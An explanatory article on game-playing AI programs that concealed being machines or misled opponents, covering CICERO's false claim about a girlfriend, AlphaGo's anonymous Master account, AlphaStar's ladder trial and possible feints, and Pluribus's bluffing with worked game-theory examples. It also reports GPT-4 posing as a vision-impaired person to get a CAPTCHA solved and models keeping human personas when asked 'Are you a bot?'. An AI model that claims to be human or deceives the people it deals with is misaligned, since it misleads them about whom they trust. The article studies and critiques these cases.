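# Game-playing AI that hid from human opponents that it was a machine, and what the cases show about deception in games

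## What hiding one's identity and misleading an opponent mean in a game

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have played board games, card games, video games and bargaining exercises against people who did not know they faced a machine. One was CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. During an online game in 2022, its servers failed for ten minutes, and when it returned, a human player asked where it had been. CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems misled others, call the reply a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have made the other player trust CICERO more.

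The reply was false, but it contained nothing untrue about CICERO's armies, allies or next move. People use "deception" for several things a player can do to an opponent, and a program can do one without doing the others.

### What an opponent can be wrong about

Identity concealment means letting an opponent believe that a machine player is a person, or leading them to believe it. Often this happens through non-disclosure, where nobody tells the opponent that the player is a machine. CICERO went further when it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was a false human claim, a statement by a machine player that could be true only of a person. The other player had asked where CICERO was, not whether it was a machine. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how AI models answer questions about their identity, uses a narrower category, the explicit human claim. CICERO's reply would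 probably not have qualified, because the model must claim to be human or deny being an AI.

Players can also mislead opponents about their plans. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then all reveal their orders at the same moment, so each has to guess whether the others will keep their promises. A misrepresented intention is a message or move that leads an opponent to expect an action the player does not plan. AlphaStar, which the company DeepMind built for the war game StarCraft II, did this without language. Park and colleagues describe how it sent forces to an area as a distraction, with no attack to follow. Such a move is called a feint, because it is meant to draw attention away from the real attack. A broken commitment is saying one will do something and then not doing it, whatever the reason. In the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022),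 Meta's team points out that a Diplomacy partner may be dishonest or may simply change plans. The player under attack cannot tell which happened from the move alone.

A player can also mislead an opponent about its preferences, which for a program are the payoffs that the game or its designers attach to each outcome. In 2017, a team from Meta trained a program to negotiate with people over a set of items. According to Park and colleagues, it feigned interest in items of no real value to it so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up.

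Some games also assign secret roles. In Among Us, a few impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship, sabotage it and kill crewmates, while the survivors discuss who is guilty and vote. Hiding such a role, called role concealment, does not require an outright lie. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents and found that deception mostly took the form of equivocation. Bluffing in poker is similar, because the rules hide a player's cards and leave the player free to act as if they were stronger than they are.

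Researchers can measure separately whether players misjudge an opponent's identity and whether they misjudge its honesty. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people who played against CICERO marked whether they thought another player was an AI and whether they thought a message was a lie. A player can recognize the AI and still believe its promises, or think it is human and distrust everything it writes.

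### Who decides on the concealment

When a machine passes for a person, it matters who is responsible. Sometimes the experimenters or the company don't disclose that a player is a machine. The program plays under an ordinary account, and its opponents assume it is a person. This was the case in CICERO's 40 games in an online league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers did not explicitly inform participants that they were playing with an AI in that particular game, and that they told all players after the research had ended. Companies may have their own reasons for wanting bots that play like people. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) mentions using them to populate an online game until enough humans have joined. When people conceal the program's identity, the program only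 has to play in a way that doesn't reveal it, so even a chess program that cannot produce words could pass for a person.

In other cases, somebody instructs the system to pose as a person or builds it for that purpose. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to chat as one of the paper's authors and tested on 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams rather than games, researchers told three commercial models of the time to keep up a human persona, then asked each model questions such as "Are you a bot?" 20 times each. None of the answers identified the model as an AI.

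*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) used a milder set-up, asking sixteen openly available models about their knowledge and expertise but not directly whether they were AIs. With no role, or with the role of an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers. When instructed to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a musician or a business owner, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average. In a separate test, adding one sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions, which told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, raised the share from 22.7% to 66.6%. The models differed a good deal, so the instructions do not fully explain the results, but a model's false claim to be human when instructed to play one is at least as much evidence about the instructions as about the model.

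The remaining possibility is that the system itself chooses the pretence as a means to win. People tend to mean this when they speak of deceptive machines, and it is the hardest possibility to establish. The best-known candidate comes from a test rather than a game. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation testing GPT-4's ability to manipulate people, gave the OpenAI model the task of getting a human to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle. When the worker it contacted asked about its identity, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with a vision impairment. Park and colleagues stress that nobody had suggested lying, but also note that a human evaluator gave the model hints several times when it got stuck.

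To put a game-playing program in this class, one would want to know that nobody had written the pretence into its instructions. One would also want some sign that the program chose the pretence for its effect on the game, since a program can produce a human-sounding sentence for other reasons. Concealment can also have more than one source in the same case. Meta withheld CICERO's label, and CICERO then made a false claim that presented it as human, which Meta's decision does not explain. The same test applies to each case in the sections that follow: did people decide on the concealment, did they order the program to carry it out, or did the program arrive at it?

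### The kinds of game, and how programs learn them

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. For two players, this means their payoffs u₁ and u₂ add up to zero in every outcome. Chess, Go, two-player poker and one-on-one StarCraft matches are all zero-sum. Neither side has anything to offer the other, so Bakhtin and colleagues describe communication in such purely adversarial games as having no value.

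In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Bargaining is also a mixed-motive game, since both sides may prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about its terms.

Diplomacy is a less obvious case, because the scoring in CICERO's games divided a fixed total among seven players. But any two players can work together to gain at a third's expense, and they usually have to. All units have equal strength, so one army cannot dislodge another without support, which may come from another player's units. Much of the negotiation is about giving and receiving this support.

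Hidden information can appear on either side of this division. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and StarCraft players see only part of the map. *Four Bridges* (2026) isolates this feature in an experimental game in which four AI agents spread over four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent that does not share it, and the fourth is deadly. Only one agent knows which room is deadly. The researchers tested eight models as the informed agent and observed deception, although they had not instructed any model to deceive. In six of the eight, deception dropped sharply once all the agents learned that one of them knew the deadly room. The deception apparently depended less on the secret itself than on the other agents not knowing that anyone had one.

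Finally, some games allow free conversation. Talk in Diplomacy is normally cheap talk, meaning messages that players can send freely and that bind nobody, but *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes a protocol that lets Diplomacy programs agree on binding contracts. Conversation also changes what a program must do to pass for a person. A Go program's opponents have little to judge it by apart from its moves, whereas CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, any of which could have revealed that it was a machine.

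Self-play, a technique that recurs in these programs, trains a program by having it play against copies of itself and shifting it towards whatever worked. In finite two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play methods converge on an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the game is balanced, a program that plays its part of the equilibrium will not lose on average. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a self-play program for a version of Diplomacy without talk did poorly among several human players, because it had learned to play in ways that did not fit the norms and expectations of potential human allies.

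A language model is a program trained on text to predict and produce text. CICERO's language model was trained first on internet text and then on messages from 40,408 games between people, to predict what a player would write next in a given situation. A model trained this way can write that it is on the phone with its girlfriend because people write such things, without calculating any advantage. CICERO's planning component did calculate advantage, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the players' moves for the current turn.

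### What the rules permit

Much of the deception in these games is fair play. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, once made a large bet without the best cards and scared the professionals at the table into folding, which is good poker. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players in negotiation "may say anything they wish", and neither their words nor their written agreements bind them. In one of the rulebook's examples of how units block each other, a Russian player promises Germany to leave Prussia and then stays. Meta's *AI Gameplay*, a page about CICERO, likewise says that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal".

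Taken literally, "anything they wish" covers claiming to have a girlfriend. A defender of concealment could fairly add that online Diplomacy is often anonymous. *webDip Info*, a guide to tournaments on webDiplomacy, the site where CICERO played, prohibits discussing identities in anonymous games, and the site notifies its users that it has taken part in AI research. But this anonymity hides which person is playing which country, and someone who accepts it has not obviously accepted that one of the countries may be played by a machine.

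The sites treat lies about the game and facts about the players differently. webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* allows lying but bars players from holding a second account or joining a public game with friends. In a private game, every player must know about any real-life connections before the start. The reason given is that outside ties lead to alliances for reasons unrelated to the game. The *Site Rules* of Backstabbr, another Diplomacy site, allow players to lie to allies and break promises but ban secretly controlling two players or impersonating another person. Neither set of rules has a clause on machine players, so neither decides whether CICERO's silence was acceptable. But they make it hard to argue that permission to lie about one's plans extends to misleading people about who is playing.

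The British Gambling Commission's *RTS 16* applies to online poker played for money. An operator that uses programs to gamble on its own behalf against customers must clearly tell them so, and the guidance lists poker robots as an example. The standard does not restrict how such a robot plays its cards. Zynga, which runs a poker game, bans automated players and says it does not use any of its own against real users.

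People may also mind the pretence for reasons unrelated to winning. In *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers*, a study of computer-generated training partners, three of four groups of participants worried that they might not be able to tell such a partner from a human. The paper warns that people who discover that a challenger is an AI could feel tricked or unfairly treated. They could feel this way even if the challenger had never bluffed.

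A game's rules can also be written to let players hide their identity. In the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine poses as a person in a written conversation and an interrogator tries to detect it. The interrogator knows about the pretence from the start, much as a poker player knows that an opponent's large bet may be a bluff. CICERO's opponents, by contrast, had joined a league to play Diplomacy.

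## Why a player gains by hiding what it is or what it plans

Poker players know that their opponents bluff, and bluffs work anyway. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, defines bluffing partly by its purpose of misleading the opponent. But in a simplified poker hand, a player who cares only about chips and has no such purpose will make the same bets.

### A bluff in numbers

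Players A and B play for a pot of 2 chips. A is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a sure loser, and B cannot see which. A can bet 2 chips or check, which means betting nothing. If A checks, the better hand wins the pot. If A bets, B can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the 2 chips, in which case the better hand wins.

Suppose A never bluffs, betting only with winning hands. B knows this and folds to every bet. A collects the pot of 2 in half the hands and nothing in the other half, an average of 1.0 a hand, which is what A would make with the cards face up.

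Betting every hand is no better for A, because half of its bets are then bluffs. B loses 2 chips by calling against a winning hand but gains 4 by calling against a bluff (the pot plus A's bet), so B should always call. A then gains 4 chips with each winning hand and loses 2 with each losing hand, which again averages 1.0 per hand.

A does better by bluffing just often enough that calling and folding earn B the same on average. Let q be the share of A's bets that are bluffs. Calling earns B 4q − 2(1 − q) on average, and folding earns 0. These are equal when q = 1/3, so A should bluff once for every two bets with a winner. A bets every winner, and winners and losers are equally common, so A should bet half the losers.

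B must also call often enough to make A indifferent between bluffing and checking with a losing hand. If B calls with probability c, A earns an average of 2(1 − c) − 2c by bluffing and 0 by checking. These are equal when c = 1/2, so B calls half the time. The two players' strategies together form an equilibrium.

A's winning hands earn 2 chips when B folds and 4 when B calls, an average of 3. A's losing hands earn 0 on average, whether A bluffs or checks. Over all hands A averages 1.5 chips, half a chip more than without bluffing. The extra half chip comes from the winning hands, because A's bluffs make it a mistake for B to fold to every bet.

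After A bets, B correctly believes that A has a winner two times in three. A has to hide only the card, and could announce the rule "I bet every winner and half my losers" and still average 1.5, whatever B did in reply.

So bluffing can follow from maximising winnings, without any special aim to deceive. Whether it counts as deception depends on the definition. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines an action as deceptive, roughly, if another available action would have left the opponent with beliefs closer to the truth. A's bluff meets this definition, because after the bet B believes there is a one in three chance that A's card is a losing one, whereas a check would have revealed that it was. But Sobel points out that a bluff need not involve a lie, since a bet, unlike a sentence, has no fixed meaning.

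### How Pluribus came to bluff

Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand. Pluribus, the program whose large bet scared professionals into folding, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five that everyone can see. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy through self-play, without using any records of human games (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

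The method, counterfactual regret minimisation, starts with copies of the program playing at random. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every other available action would have earned against the copies' current strategies. For each action, it subtracts what the player actually earned and adds the result to a running total, which Brown and Sandholm call the action's regret. In later hands the player chooses actions with higher regret more often.

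In the two-player example, this method would produce bluffs by itself. As long as the copies fold too often, betting with a losing hand earns more than checking, so the regret value for betting rises and the program bluffs more. Calling then becomes profitable, so the copies call more and bluffing becomes less attractive. With six players, the method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans instead. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

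During a match, Pluribus refines this strategy by searching ahead. Before acting, it calculates what it would do with every hand it might be holding, balances its actions across all of them, and then plays the hand it has. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, explained that this balance matters because a player who always bluffs is too predictable, while opponents know to fold to a big bet from one who never bluffs. Brown gave the same reason for the program's bluffs in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*. It is also why A earned only 1.0 by betting only its winning hands.

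In the main match, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a group of 13, each with more than $1 million in career winnings. The 13 shared $50,000 according to their results, with a guaranteed minimum of $0.40 a hand. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $5 at the stakes they used. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

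This figure includes a correction for luck, made partly by subtracting an estimate of what good cards were worth. *Playing the Player* (2025), a paper on adaptive poker programs, shows that without the correction Pluribus finished with a net loss. The result could still be right, because professionals can easily lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck, and the correction is designed not to favour either side. But the margin was not overwhelming. The standard error was 25, and the reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, to just above the usual 0.05 limit. Facebook's announcement gives a p-value of 0.021 for the same match.

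In another format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 15, p = 0.014). A third professional, Linus Loeliger, later played under the same conditions and lost, but by a margin small enough to be compatible with a draw.

The matches measured winnings, so they don't show how much Pluribus gained from bluffing. Carnegie Mellon University published a clip of a massive bluff that worked, but that was only one hand. Elias thought the program's main strength was consistently mixing its actions at random, which he said most people can't do. The training is better evidence of where the bluffs came from, because the program had no human examples to copy and adjusted its play only according to what its actions earned.

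Pluribus did all this without hiding its identity. The professionals played under aliases and did not know which person was behind each one, but Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) states that the researchers "made no effort to mask the identity of Pluribus". The aliases stayed the same throughout, so the professionals could study each opponent's habits.

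### When words carry information

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) contrasts poker, where players can communicate only through the size and timing of their bets, with Diplomacy, where language and trust are part of the strategy. Promises matter in Diplomacy even though a player risks nothing by making one, whereas a bluff in poker puts chips at risk. One might otherwise expect players to ignore promises for that reason.

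Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think a message can be informative even if sending it does not directly change anyone's payoff. The listener's response does affect payoffs, and a speaker may be worse off if the listener believes something false. In their example, a company wants to give a demanding job to an able applicant and an easy job to a less able one. If the applicant would also be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

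In a game of pure conflict, a player always has a reason to mislead its opponent. For example, an attacker may plan to march north or south, and a defender must guess which after the attacker has had a chance to send a message. If the defender believed the message, the attacker would lie, and if the defender assumed the opposite of the message, the attacker would tell the truth. The defender therefore does best to ignore the message, which makes its content irrelevant.

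Most negotiations fall somewhere between these cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, where the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two players' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

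An invented example shows why a range can be believable when an exact figure is not. An ally under attack needs between 0 and 100 soldiers, with every number equally likely, and only the ally knows how many. The helper wants to send exactly that number, while the ally always wants 10 more. Each side is less satisfied the further the number sent is from the number it wants, whether above or below. If the helper believed exact requests, the ally would add 10 to its request. If the helper then subtracted 10, the ally would add 20, and so on.

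Now suppose the ally can say only "few", meaning a need below 30, or "many", meaning a need above 30. The helper responds with the middle of the range, sending 15 or 65. An ally who needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both, so either message is equally good. For any other need, the truthful message gives the better result. The ally would still like to exaggerate, but the only exaggeration available is too large to be worthwhile. If the ally wanted 25 or more extra soldiers, the helper would ignore even these messages and send 50 every time.

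Players in equilibrium may not use the information they could share. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. They find this implausible when players share a language and have no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

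A lie works only if listeners usually have reason to believe messages of that kind. As Sobel notes, a receiver who ignores the sender's messages cannot be deceived by them. Bluffing in the poker example has the same limit, although a bet is not cheap talk. A's bluffs sometimes make B fold because A holds a winner in two of every three bets. If A bluffed with every loser, B would always call. Likewise, a Diplomacy player who promises support while planning to attack depends on most other promises of support being true. Each false promise that players discover gives them less reason to believe the next one.

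People seem to be more honest, and more trusting, than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk jointly gained more than the theoretical maximum for players who lie whenever it helps them. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie. If so, a program that chose its words purely for advantage could do better against people than the theory predicts, because its opponents would trust it as if it were as honest as other people. A later section covers language models that break promises in social games, a more direct test of what such programs do.

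### What a label can cost a machine

A player's beliefs about who an opponent is can affect the game much as beliefs about the opponent's plans do. In another invented game, a player decides whether to support a stranger. A player who gives support gains 3 points if the stranger returns it and loses 4 if not. A player who withholds support scores 0. If the chance of return is p, giving support scores 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 4/7, about 57%.

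Suppose, using made-up figures, that players expect people to return support 70% of the time and machines 30% of the time. Supporting a known person then brings an expected gain of 0.9, and supporting a known machine an expected loss of 1.9, so players don't support a labelled machine. The prisoner's dilemma experiment covered later measured how a bot label affects cooperation.

Without labels, players must judge by the share of machines among the strangers they meet. If this share is m, the chance of return is 0.7 − 0.4m, which stays above 4/7 as long as m is below 9/28, or about 32%. With 20% machines, the chance is 62% and support earns 0.34 on average. Everybody then gets support, including the machines, which would get none if they were labeled.

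A machine's gain from hiding depends on what players believe about machines, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose machines return support 70% of the time, as people do, but players expect only 30%. Nobody supports a labelled machine, so nobody learns that it would have returned the favour. In this case concealment helps both sides, because the machine gets support and its partner earns the same 0.9 as with a person.

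The machine has the same incentive to hide if the belief is correct, but hiding then harms other players. When 20% of players are machines and none are labeled, a player earns an average of 0.34 per stranger. Labels would let that player support only people and earn 0.72 per stranger, counting the machines as zero. A developer who argues that prejudice against machines justifies non-disclosure therefore needs evidence about how the machine behaves.

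Above the threshold, unlabelled people lose support too. If 40% of strangers are machines, the chance that a stranger returns support falls to 54%, and supporting a stranger loses 0.22 on average. Players therefore refuse everyone they cannot identify, including the 60% who are people, whom they would support if they could identify them.

Saying that they are human doesn't help those people, because a machine that wants support has the same reason to say it. In Farrell and Rabin's example, every applicant likewise claims high ability when all of them want the demanding job. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such cheap talk from models in which players can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If people could easily prove that they were human, they would do so once support depended on it, and anyone who offered no proof could be recognized as a machine.

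How players treat a stranger depends on what share of the accounts they believe are run by machines. If they think no machines are taking part, they will treat every stranger as a person, even when half are machines. An operator therefore gains more when players don't suspect that machines are present than when they know about the machines but can't tell which accounts are theirs. In both situations, the operator may simply call the accounts "unlabelled".

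In the poker example, it matters much less whether B thinks A is a person or a machine. A's strategy averages 1.5 either way, because B has no reply that can exploit it. Programs that fall short of an equilibrium gain more from hiding that they are machines. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2, a team battle game, as they gained experience against them. Such weaknesses are easier to look for when players know which opponent is the machine, and some Diplomacy players did try to identify the bot in their games.

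### Reputation, repeated meetings and being found out

These examples all treat each meeting as if it were the only one. In a repeated game, players learn from what their opponents do. Suppose 20% of players are machines and, as expected, people return support 70% of the time and machines 30%. If a stranger fails to return support once, the chance that it is a machine rises from 20% to about 37%. The chance that it will return support next time falls to about 55%, just below the 57% needed. One failure is therefore enough to end the support, even if the stranger is a person. If the stranger does return support, the chance that it is a machine drops to about 10%. A machine can therefore earn trust by returning support, provided somebody supports it in the first place.

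Lying is also riskier when players meet repeatedly, because a player who gains by breaking a promise this turn may not be believed the next time. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to be honest, until a betrayal is worth more than the trust it would destroy. Players who were not involved may distrust the betrayer too, if they hear about the betrayal or can look up the account's history. But an operator who can move a program to a new account can leave its reputation behind.

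The models also leave out the penalty for being found out. In the support game, a machine that players discover does no worse than one labeled from the start, since neither gets support, so the machine risks nothing by hiding. In reality, people may resent the concealment itself and retaliate, or a site may ban the account. Suppose the machine gains 1 point by passing as a person, but if discovered, it loses that point and takes a penalty as well. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points before hiding leaves the machine worse off on average.

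Economists have added penalties of this kind to their models. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied players who can talk without penalty but can also send messages in which misreporting carries one. As the penalty becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. For a game-playing program, the penalty may not affect its choices at all. A ban or public anger falls on the company or the researchers, and a program trained only to win the current game has no reason to avoid either unless its designers build the penalty into what it is trained to maximise.

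## Go and StarCraft programs on public servers under unmarked accounts

Around New Year 2017, a new version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played anonymously on two Asian servers and beat dozens of the world's best professionals without losing a game. Its opponents saw only an account name, whereas Lee Sedol, a top player who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, had known he was facing a program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Both see every stone, so neither can bluff about a hidden position.

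### Sixty games as Master

The account appeared on the Tygem server on 29 December 2016 as "Magister" and became "Master" the next day. On 1 January DeepMind moved to a second server, FoxGo. The program played about ten games a day at fast time controls. It beat the world number one, Ke Jie, and, according to International Business Times, Park Jung-hwan and Iyama Yuta, ranked third and fifth. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) gives the final score as 60–0, while Gizmodo (2017) counts one tie among the 60 games. The discrepancy is likely due to the game against Chen Yaoye, which by some reports ended in a tie only because his connection timed out (*Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, Scientific American).

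Players soon suspected that Master was a machine, because the previously unknown account had won dozens of quick games in a row and hardly rested between them. There were rumours that it was AlphaGo, but many observers thought another team might be responsible, since Chinese and South Korean scientists were also trying to build a program this strong. After losing to Master, the Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat it.

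After the 59th game, word came in the server's chatroom that Aja Huang of DeepMind was controlling the account. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed on Twitter on 4 January that Master was AlphaGo. He said the games were unofficial and meant to check that the prototype was "working as well as we hoped", according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017). He also thanked everyone who had played against the two accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI has been secretly dominating online Go players* (2017).

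This explains why DeepMind wanted the games but not why it wanted them to be anonymous. One clear advantage was that AlphaGo, which had played only about a dozen public games, could use an ordinary account to play 60 more within a week against professionals who had not prepared for it. But the series was a weak blind trial, meaning a test in which participants are not told which players are machines. Many people had guessed that Master was a machine well before the end, so later opponents may not have played as they would against a person.

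The anonymity probably made little difference to the score, which was very one-sided. The time limits are a better reason for caution about the score. Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, told Scientific American that fast games favour the computer, though he still expected their results to correlate strongly with those of slow tournament games.

The professionals had agreed to play a fast game against a strong stranger. Scientific American doesn't mention anyone telling them that the stranger might be a program, and Hassabis thanked them after the games were over. The reactions Fortune (2017) reported were about being outplayed. Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had overturned Go players' control and judgment, and another player said Ke Jie was shocked and kept repeating that it was too strong. Later that year, DeepMind (2017) said the online games had influenced many leading professionals, including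 Ke Jie. The players may well have valued the games, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to take part in a test.

### AlphaStar on the European ladder

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy the other side's buildings, all in real time. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten games it played against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. Critics objected that its speed and precision were superhuman. In January 2019 Komincz won a live game against a prototype with a more restricted view of the map. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, he won by exploiting the prototype's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

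That July, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the game's ranked online competition. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* set out the terms. Players could opt in through a pop-up window and change their minds at any time. Anyone who opted in might meet AlphaStar through normal matchmaking, but nobody would tell them which match it was, or when and how often AlphaStar was playing. The result would count towards their rating as usual. DeepMind would use the replays in its research, although AlphaStar would not learn from the games.

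DeepMind also explained in the notice that it kept AlphaStar anonymous to see how it did when players "use their usual mix of strategies", under the same conditions from match to match. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that the team wanted something like a blind experiment. Komincz's win illustrates the concern that players might change their strategies against a known program, since he knew he was facing one when he found its weakness.

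Because of this design, the trial could not show how AlphaStar would do against people who were looking for such weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the blind conditions do not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

They tested three versions, each with all three of the game's "races", which have different units and buildings:

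| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | Above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 further days of playing other versions of the program | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 17 more days of the same (44 in all) | 30 | Above 99.8% of players |

The final version's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all at Grandmaster level, the ladder's highest league. The comparison group was about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The final version won 61 of its 90 games. The ladder matches players by skill, so most of its opponents were also very strong.

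### How the anonymity broke down

The researchers stopped the middle version's run while its rating was still rising because its anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. For the final version, they used several accounts, partly to play games in parallel and partly to avoid identification.

They started the new accounts at ratings based on their estimates for the middle version, so they could no longer read the final rating off the ladder. Instead, they calculated it from the match results, using a statistical model that Blizzard supplied. They tested this method on Wünsch's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 that the game reported. The extra secrecy therefore probably did not distort the rating much.

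Vinyals and colleagues do not say how players identified the middle version. An anonymous name would not have been enough, because people often use one on the ladder. The style of play might have helped. AlphaStar could select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, and could target places outside its camera view more accurately, although the researchers say it did not seem to exploit these abilities. Wünsch, a co-author of the paper who advised the team, described its control of units as excellent and precise. He also noticed that it sometimes missed some of what he was doing when he did several things at once. Players who had opted in knew that AlphaStar was on the ladder, so they had a reason to look for such signs.

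Some of the measures that made the contest fairer must also have made AlphaStar harder to spot. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view similar to a person's. It had learned from 971,000 replays of human games, and later training penalised it for playing too differently from people. The researchers used the human data to help it discover strategies and keep its play varied. None of the training rewarded AlphaStar for being mistaken for a person, whereas judges in some competitions score bots on how human they seem.

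### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

Apart from its accounts, AlphaStar also features in discussions of deception because of how it played. Park and colleagues write that its game data show it learned to feint, sending decoys to places where it had "no intention of launching an attack". They add that such abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active human players. They cite Vinyals and colleagues for the percentage and a 2019 article by Piper for the feints.

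AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but this does not mean it beat that many. It played only a tiny fraction of them, and the final version lost 29 games.

The evidence for the feints is also weaker than it looks. Vinyals and colleagues do not mention them, and Piper's article is probably a Vox report on the exhibition games that the blog post *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (pbokelly, 2019) quoted on 25 January 2019. If so, it appeared almost six months before the ladder trial was announced and describes a different version of AlphaStar, which had no limited camera, could act more often and played only one race on one map. We would need evidence that both versions behaved the same way before using anything the exhibition version did to explain the later version's rating.

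DeepMind (2019) released the replays of the ladder games, so in principle anyone can look for feints in them. But replays show what the units did, not why. Suppose AlphaStar sends a dozen units north, the opponent's army goes to meet them, and AlphaStar's main force attacks in the south. The move north could be a feint, or it could be a real attack that AlphaStar abandoned when the defenders arrived, before attacking the gap they had left.

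The training doesn't settle the question either. If the human players in the replays used feints, AlphaStar could have learned them by imitation. Later training rewarded it for winning, which could have reinforced the use of decoys that drew defenders away. This is more plausible because, during training, the part of the system that estimated who was winning received information from the opponent's side as well as AlphaStar's own. When a decoy worked, that estimate could have improved as soon as the defenders moved, reinforcing the decoy long before the game ended. AlphaStar would then be sending decoys because they had misled opponents in the past, not by accident.

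Showing that AlphaStar intended to mislead would require more evidence, such as a sign that it chose the move because of what the opponent would believe. Its design makes such a sign hard to find. A poker program like Pluribus searches ahead before it acts, and researchers can examine that search. AlphaStar uses a neural network that produces the next action from what it has observed so far, without simulating possible continuations. The network has a memory, so it might carry something like a plan from one moment to the next, but the paper does not identify one.

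To test whether AlphaStar meant to mislead opponents, researchers could count apparent decoys in the replays of the supervised and final versions. If both used them equally often, imitation would be the simplest explanation. Researchers could also rerun the same position with and without an enemy scout watching the decoy's route, placed where AlphaStar can see it. If AlphaStar sent decoys mainly when the opponent could see them, that would be much better evidence of a feint. Neither Park and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues report a test of this kind. AlphaStar may have made moves that misled opponents, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it intended to.

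### What the players had agreed to

In both cases, people at DeepMind hid the program's identity only by having it play under unmarked accounts. Neither program exchanged messages with its opponents, so neither could claim to be human or avoid a question about it.

AlphaStar played only against StarCraft players who had opted in, as most did. These players knew that a future opponent might be AlphaStar, that nobody would point it out and that a loss would lower their rating. The Go professionals had no comparable choice. They lost to a company's prototype in front of spectators, and Gu Li offered a large reward without knowing whose program it was.

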